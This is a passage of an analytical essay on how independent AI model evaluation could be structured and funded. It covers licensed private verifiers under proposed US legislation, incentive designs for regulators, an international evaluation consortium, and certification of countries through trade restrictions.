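All these schemes draw partly on the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's idea of "regulatory markets". The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a very low risk that a model will help someone build a biological weapon. It then licenses private regulators, each with its own rules and tests for achieving that outcome. Developers must pay for oversight from one of them, and the government withdraws the licence of any regulator that fails to achieve the outcome.

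Unlike ordinary auditors, the private regulators in this system also write the detailed rules. LawAI summarises the case for this. Officials understand AI less well than the companies that build it, and rules a legislature fixes in advance will soon be out of date. Private regulators can stay closer to the technology, and competition should push them to find better or cheaper tests.

The policy writer Dean Ball developed a related proposal, and the non-profit Fathom turned it into model legislation. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source. Fathom also welcomed the federal bill, and its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, said the answer was "a competitive market of independent verifiers" that government could count on (Fathom). In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, however, companies opt in to verification in return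 for trust and "legal clarity". Hadfield's proposal would make verification mandatory for developers, and the federal bill would do so for the largest ones.

Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no money from corporations, including frontier developers. The statement doesn't name the philanthropists, so readers can't tell whether any of them own shares in developers or prospective verifiers. There is no sign that they do. But the federal bill would make IVOs disclose where their money comes from, and it would be reasonable to expect the same of the main organisation promoting them.

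Fathom's work also shows why donors may have to pay for the law itself. A bill that forced developers to hire a verifier would benefit all future verifiers, so each can free ride on the others' efforts to pass it. Fathom's donors have paid to draft and promote such bills, much as AVERI's donors have paid for methods that other auditors will use.

### How to reward a private regulator

A market of regulators can fail even if the government is willing to pay for good work. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han compared two ways for a government to reward regulators, using a game model in which regulators and AI companies copy whatever strategies have been successful. A "bounty" pays regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, while a "vigilant" incentive pays them unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

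The bounty can discourage the careful inspection it is meant to reward. Suppose careful inspection costs a regulator $2m a year more than careless inspection, and companies know which regulators are careful. They behave safely under a careful regulator and cut corners under a careless one. The careful regulator then catches nobody and earns no bounty, which leaves it $2m a year worse off than its careless rival, so regulators soon stop inspecting carefully.

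Now suppose the government pays each regulator $5m a year but withholds the money if it discovers a missed violation. A careful regulator keeps $3m after its extra costs. If the government discovers 60% of careless regulators' failures, a careless regulator can expect only $2m, so being careful is more profitable. If the government discovers fewer than 40%, being careless is more profitable again. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why this kind of market still needs a competent government that checks some of the regulators' work itself.

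The FRONTIER Act contains something close to the vigilant incentive. The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless the IVO showed that it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The IVO's future fees would serve the same purpose as the $5m. How well this worked would depend on whether the department found failures before a catastrophe revealed them.

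### Developers who hire their own referees

LawAI objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers under these schemes, and it prefers compulsory insurance. Supporters of IVOs can answer that the government would license verifiers and set their goals, and could also assign verifiers to developers.

Certifying auditors did little by itself in Gujarat, but the federal bill would do more than license IVOs. Reports would go directly to officials, and the department could order a further assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. This resembles the repeat measurements that helped keep auditors honest in Gujarat. Such checks would work best if they were frequent, unannounced and carried out by a different IVO, but the bill requires none of these conditions.

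The FRONTIER Act would also make licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove with clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection of this kind, perhaps nobody would found an IVO, because one disaster could bankrupt a company with $50m in assets. Immunity is thus a benefit for founders, as the shield in the first version of SB 813 was for developers. But it leaves loss of the licence as almost the only serious penalty for careless work, and the department might hesitate to impose that penalty if only two IVOs existed.

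A public goal can stop verifiers from competing to offer easier standards if the goal is precise. The federal bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. In the earlier example, a $2bn precaution cuts the chance of a $1tn disaster from 2% to 1%. If the model's expected benefits are $50bn, they exceed the $20bn of expected harm, so on a literal reading the model passes without the precaution, even though the precaution would cut expected harm by $10bn, five times its cost. Two honest IVOs could also disagree widely about the benefits, and a developer would prefer the more optimistic one. The department could reduce this disagreement through its regulations, which must set minimum requirements for assessments.

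Having the state assign verifiers would answer the objection most directly, but none of these laws provides for it. The federal bill says that the developer "shall retain" an IVO, so Congress would probably have to amend it before officials could choose. The department could then assign each developer an IVO for several years, long enough to learn the developer's systems, at a fee the developer couldn't negotiate. But developers would lose the chance to pick the verifier that knows their technology best, and verifiers would compete for the department's favour more than for clients. That could slow the innovation that regulatory markets are supposed to encourage, though verifiers competing for clients might well find new ways to be lenient.

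### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic's bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

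Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue a provisional order suspending a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and the developer could then challenge the order, according to Rep. Trahan's office. Anthropic's version would require the government to make its case first, while the model kept running. A court hearing protects a developer from an official who wants to punish it for political reasons, but an imminent risk may cause harm before the hearing takes place.

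The lack of a licensing requirement matters more for who would found a verifier. A new evaluator could start work sooner and at lower cost, and a developer could keep using firms it already knew, as Anthropic does with Accenture. But the government could not punish poor work by revoking an evaluator's licence, the main penalty in the FRONTIER Act.

Critics also objected that the draft would override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws too, including the Illinois audit requirement, but it would replace that requirement with a similar one and add licensed verifiers for the largest developers.

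## Proposals for a body paid for by several countries

Illinois can make a developer hire an auditor, but if the audit leads to a safer model, people in Kenya and Japan benefit without paying. Countries that tried to share the cost of an evaluator would face the same free-riding problem as developers. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a great power with enough at stake might pay alone, like the large member of a group in Olson's theory, but warn that great powers acting separately could also push each other into a faster AI race.

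Countries have one selfish reason to pool their money, which is to avoid paying for duplicate work. If ten countries each spend $20m a year writing similar tests, the total is $200m for work that a joint team might do for $40m. Each could pay $4m instead and save $16m. But this saving attracts only countries that would have written the tests anyway, and the rest can wait for the joint team to publish its tests.

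### A consortium of developers and evaluators

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a body that would bring together frontier developers and the organisations that test their models. The consortium would set standards, advise governments and coordinate the testing, which evaluators would carry out.

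A developer would apply before training a model. The consortium would classify the model as a "frontier" or "fringe" system, mainly by the amount of computing involved. A fringe system would be one no more advanced than models evaluators already understand. Both kinds would face strict tests, but evaluators would also keep attacking a frontier system during training to look for dangerous abilities that nobody had predicted. If they found one, the consortium would warn other developers, write a new standard and perhaps coordinate a pause.

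The consortium could choose the evaluators itself, because letting developers choose might start a race to the bottom. Several evaluators would test each frontier system. Each would cover the risks it knew best and recommend approving or rejecting the system. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider keeping evaluators anonymous so that a developer couldn't punish one for recommending rejection, but they doubt this is realistic in such a close-knit field.

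Evaluators would be assigned work and couldn't bid for it, so the consortium would fix their prices. It could also raise fees for risks that evaluators neglected. For example, if every evaluator wanted to test for cyberattacks and none wanted to study threats to the financial system, it could raise the fee for financial risks until one accepted the work. American antitrust law also covers non-profits, so regulators might have to order the fixed prices, or the consortium might need an exemption.

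Evaluators would need accreditation for each type of risk, and panels of experts without conflicts of interest could grant it. Only a few organisations could hold each accreditation at a time, so they would have to compete on thoroughness. This limit could backfire while evaluators are scarce. If only two organisations in the world could test properly for biological risks and one did careless work, the consortium might keep it on because no one could replace it.

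Gruetzemacher and colleagues are unsure whether developers should be full members. One option they suggest is to let members with conflicts of interest belong without taking part in decisions. This would protect the standards, but developers would lose influence over the tests, which is one of their main reasons to join.

### Four ways to pay for it

Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that it is "unclear how the proposed consortium could be funded". Raising money is the fifth of six steps in their plan, after more research and a workshop.

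One option is for evaluators to charge the developers they test and pass some of the money to the consortium as dues. The companies that profit from AI would then pay, but a dissatisfied developer could leave and take its fees with it, as one could at the Frontier Model Forum. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that research consortia have failed after losing a member that contributed far more than the others.

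Governments could subsidise the consortium instead, but they might then try to influence its decisions by threatening to cut its funding. Splitting the cost among many governments would weaken such threats. If ten paid equal shares, a threat from one would put only a tenth of the budget at risk. However, ten parliaments would have to approve the money, and each could wait to see what the others did.

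The third option is to copy CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that each member state pays a yearly contribution tied to its gross domestic product (GDP) but has only one vote. Members with large economies have sometimes tried to gain influence in proportion to what they pay, and have mostly failed. The table applies CERN's funding rule to an evaluator that costs $400m a year and is worth twice that to four invented countries.

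| Country | GDP | Yearly dues | Yearly benefit | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30tn | $300m | $600m | 1 |
| B | $5tn | $50m | $100m | 1 |
| C | $4tn | $40m | $80m | 1 |
| D | $1tn | $10m | $20m | 1 |

All four countries gain from membership, but country A pays three-quarters of the bill for a quarter of the votes. It could instead spend $400m on its own evaluator and still come out $200m ahead. The other three would get a combined benefit of only $200m from a $400m evaluator, so they would be worse off funding one without country A. Country A could therefore often get its way by threatening to leave, whatever the voting rules. Country D might be tempted to leave because the others could easily cover its $10m and it would still benefit from everything they published.

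GDP is only a rough guide to who should pay. A country whose companies build frontier models earns more from AI, and creates more of the risk, than an equally rich country that only buys them. CERN's members probably have less reason to interfere than an AI evaluator's members would, because CERN's physicists rarely discover anything that could cost a member's largest companies billions. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts of a "CERN for AI", so a politician who endorses the idea may not mean a jointly funded evaluator.

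Mixing public and private money would make the consortium less dependent on either. States could pay for standards and general research, which benefit everyone, and developers could pay for tests of their own models. But each side could blame the other for any shortfall.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. The organization would leave inspecting companies mostly to national regulators, so it is not itself a shared evaluator. The proposal is still relevant because it offers countries a much stronger reward for joining than Gruetzemacher and colleagues' consortium does.

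Countries would first agree on minimum rules. For example, each might have to license any data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips and any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in Illinois. The company or an outside evaluator would test the model. The organisation would then check whether each country had put the rules into law and could enforce them.

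A country that passed would get a certificate. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them the specialised chips that AI developers need. These trade restrictions would give a country that wanted to sell AI products abroad, or to build them with imported chips, a strong commercial reason to pass.

Aviation already works similarly. A United Nations agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), audits how well each country oversees its airlines. If the American regulator finds that a country falls short of ICAO's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have related policies.

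A country that banned products from an uncertified country would deprive its own businesses of things they wanted to buy, so each country might leave the punishing to others. Trager and colleagues propose making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A country that stopped enforcing them would lose its own certificate, and with it access to the other members' markets.

Results in other industries are encouraging but hard to interpret. Trager and colleagues report that aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of that improvement. The share of countries complying with the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, which checks countries' anti-money-laundering laws, rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but nobody knows how much this reduced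 money laundering.

### Which countries must move first

The threat of losing a market works only if the market is large. Suppose a country earns $10bn a year from exporting AI products, and meeting the standard would cost it $1bn a year. Joining saves it money only if members buy more than a tenth of those exports. If the first members buy 3%, staying out costs the country $300m a year and it won't join. If larger markets that buy another 40% become members, staying out costs $4.3bn a year and joining is clearly worthwhile. Once it joins, its own market makes the threat to the next country a little stronger.

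On the supply side, the first countries to act have to include the few that dominate the production of advanced chips, because a country that makes no chips can't threaten to withhold them.

Trager and colleagues would therefore consider starting with a small group and adding members over time. They also warn that the process can reverse. In the example, if the markets that buy 40% of the exports left the agreement, the exporter would gain nothing by staying. Its departure would weaken the threat to everyone else, and the agreement could collapse.

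A body paid for by several countries would be hard to start without the United States, which is a very large market and has great influence over the supply of chips. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that President Trump has rejected calls for a coordinated global approach, although Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* suggests that his opposition to binding safety rules may be softening. The EU could use its own large market to start such a body, but in October 2026 its technology commissioner said its AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI.

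The import ban would also be difficult to enforce, because a customs officer can't tell which model wrote the code inside an imported payroll program. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. They think international trade law would probably allow the restrictions, because it makes exceptions for safety and national security. A country might still have to show that no less restrictive measure would achieve the same goal.

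Market access gives a country a reason to comply, but the organisation also needs funding, which it could raise by charging for certification. Once the large markets are in, the exporter in the example gains $3.3bn a year by joining, so a $10m fee would hardly deter it. But Trager and colleagues expect a group of like-minded states to invest in setting up the organisation. Like the founder of any new certifier, those states would pay before anyone had a reason to want its certificate.

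The two proposals could work together. Trager and colleagues' proposal relies on countries already agreeing on standards, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues' consortium would help to write. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that the consortium could also do the inspections needed for a country's certificate. The trade restrictions would then create demand for the consortium's tests.

### The network that already exists

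Nobody has founded either body. The closest existing arrangement is a network of national AI institutes and similar government offices, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China, which has several leading developers, isn't a member. In late 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

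Members have published three joint tests.

| Published | What they tested | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 on mathematics, reading and general knowledge | The American, British and Singaporean institutes |
| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages, and cybersecurity | Britain, Japan and Singapore led the language tests |
| July 2025 | Whether AI agents leak private information, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks | Nine members, without the United States |

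The tests were mainly about methods. In the first, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, experts from the three institutes met weekly and ran the same questions on a British and a Singaporean software platform to find out how their testing choices affected the results. Anyone could download the model they used, so the exercise didn't show whether ten governments could agree on access to a model that its developer was still keeping secret.

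There is no public sign of membership dues or a common budget, and members seem to have covered their own costs. For example, Australia drew on researchers at its national science agency, a university and several private organisations for the test of agents (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity part with two other members (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

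This arrangement avoids arguments over dues, and it suits work that members can divide by language. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the report on the July 2025 test, has separate sections on eight languages, including Kiswahili, Korean and Telugu. Kenya has an obvious reason to check agents in Kiswahili whatever the other members do. But an expensive test of whether a model could help build a weapon would benefit all ten members about equally, and none of them has a similar local reason to pay for it.

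Work that depends on volunteers can also stop without anyone deciding to end it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which classified what each institute did in the three joint tests, found no later one by November 2026. The network has kept meeting, however. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members gathered in Seoul in July 2026 as the network completed its first guide to best practice.

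*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a public guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is meant for outside evaluators everywhere. It explains how to choose a benchmark, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper records. It leaves out attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps someone do harm, which are among the most expensive kinds of evaluation. Ten governments could afford to give this guide away, which is weak evidence that they would jointly pay for a laboratory.

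### What different countries want

Countries with frontier developers need a joint evaluator least, because they can test models at home. Their main reason to support one is to hold foreign developers to the same standard, so that a careful American company, for example, is less likely to lose business to a careless rival abroad.

The main worry for countries with AI developers is that foreign inspectors will learn their companies' secrets. Trager and colleagues propose that each country's own regulator inspect its developers and tell the international body only what that body needs to know. They also suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, reserves board seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

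Frontier countries may also prefer to bargain over access one country at a time. In 2026 the Trump administration at one point blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, according to NDTV Profit. It agreed to give British testers early access after Britain lobbied for it. A permanent right of access for all members of a joint body would take away this bargaining power.

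A country or bloc with a large market but no leading developers can threaten to shut out products it considers unsafe, though it needs enough information to identify them. It may also want influence over the rules. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the country to be an "honest broker" in drawing up a single set of global standards and to make this the main focus of its G20 presidency. But the larger its market, the easier a country or bloc may find it to write its own rules without negotiating, as the EU has done.

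Small states lack the market power and the staff to inspect foreign developers. Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, the international organisation would monitor companies for any state that asked, so the state wouldn't have to build its own regulator or protect the secrets it collected. Aviation offers a precedent for helping states meet standards: after ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States came to train its officials. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) adds that future rules might deny powerful AI to countries that govern it badly, in which case help with meeting standards could widen a small state's access to the technology.

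### Would countries pay to see the results?

A joint evaluator could try to attract countries without frontier developers by sharing detailed results only with members. Britain's weeks of lobbying suggest some governments badly want early knowledge of new models. But Britain wanted to test the models itself, and it has a large institute that can do so.

The value of an evaluation result depends on what a government can do with it. Suppose members learn, three months before anyone else, that a new model can break into a common type of hospital software. A country with a strong cybersecurity agency can get its hospitals to fix the software in time, which might save it tens of millions of dollars. A small state with three specialists may be unable to do much with the same report.

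A large market can also get evaluation results more cheaply by requiring developers to hand them over before selling there. Results are therefore probably a moderate attraction for large markets and a weak one for small states, which would gain more from monitoring, training and tests in their own languages. The network provides little evidence on this because its members are not known to pay dues.

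### Keeping warnings from countries that don't pay

Selling results only to members would have the same drawback as the Frontier Model Forum's private warnings, because a dangerous model outside the group can still hurt people inside it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues contrast this with organic food, where a country with strict rules can keep out falsely labelled vegetables even if its neighbour lets them in.

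Suppose a warning would let a non-member halve a 1% chance of an outbreak that would cost members $50bn. The warning saves members $250m on average, so withholding it to collect $10m in dues would be foolish. If every warning is free, fewer countries could choose to pay, and the evaluator would then find fewer dangers. But a threat to withhold warnings isn't believable, because countries that haven't paid know that once the evaluator finds a serious danger, its members are better off telling everyone.

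Evaluators have good reasons to keep some findings secret. Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible, combined with "selective disclosure", which means withholding details that would help attackers, such as data on biological weapons or methods for defeating safeguards. Whether a country should see such material depends on how well it can protect it, and its wealth and record of paying dues are not reliable guides to that.

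A joint evaluator could avoid most of the problem by publishing its warnings and giving paying members other benefits, such as votes, training for their regulators, and a say in which languages and products it tests first. Trager and colleagues' trade restrictions also put pressure on non-members without keeping warnings from them, but a country cut off from chips and export markets may be less willing to cooperate in an emergency. Blomquist and colleagues caution that safety requirements shouldn't hold back poorer countries' development. A poor country might fail certification only because it couldn't afford a regulator.

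In a more recent and narrower proposal, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called in October 2026 for an international body that would keep a registry of serious incidents and set standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks (Report.az, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). The scientists want the registry to become public eventually, so countries that paid nothing could learn from it too. A registry should cost far less than testing frontier models, and one government might be willing to pay for it alone. Britain already funds a report on the state of AI safety, which Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, wants to connect with similar efforts in Singapore and the Global South.
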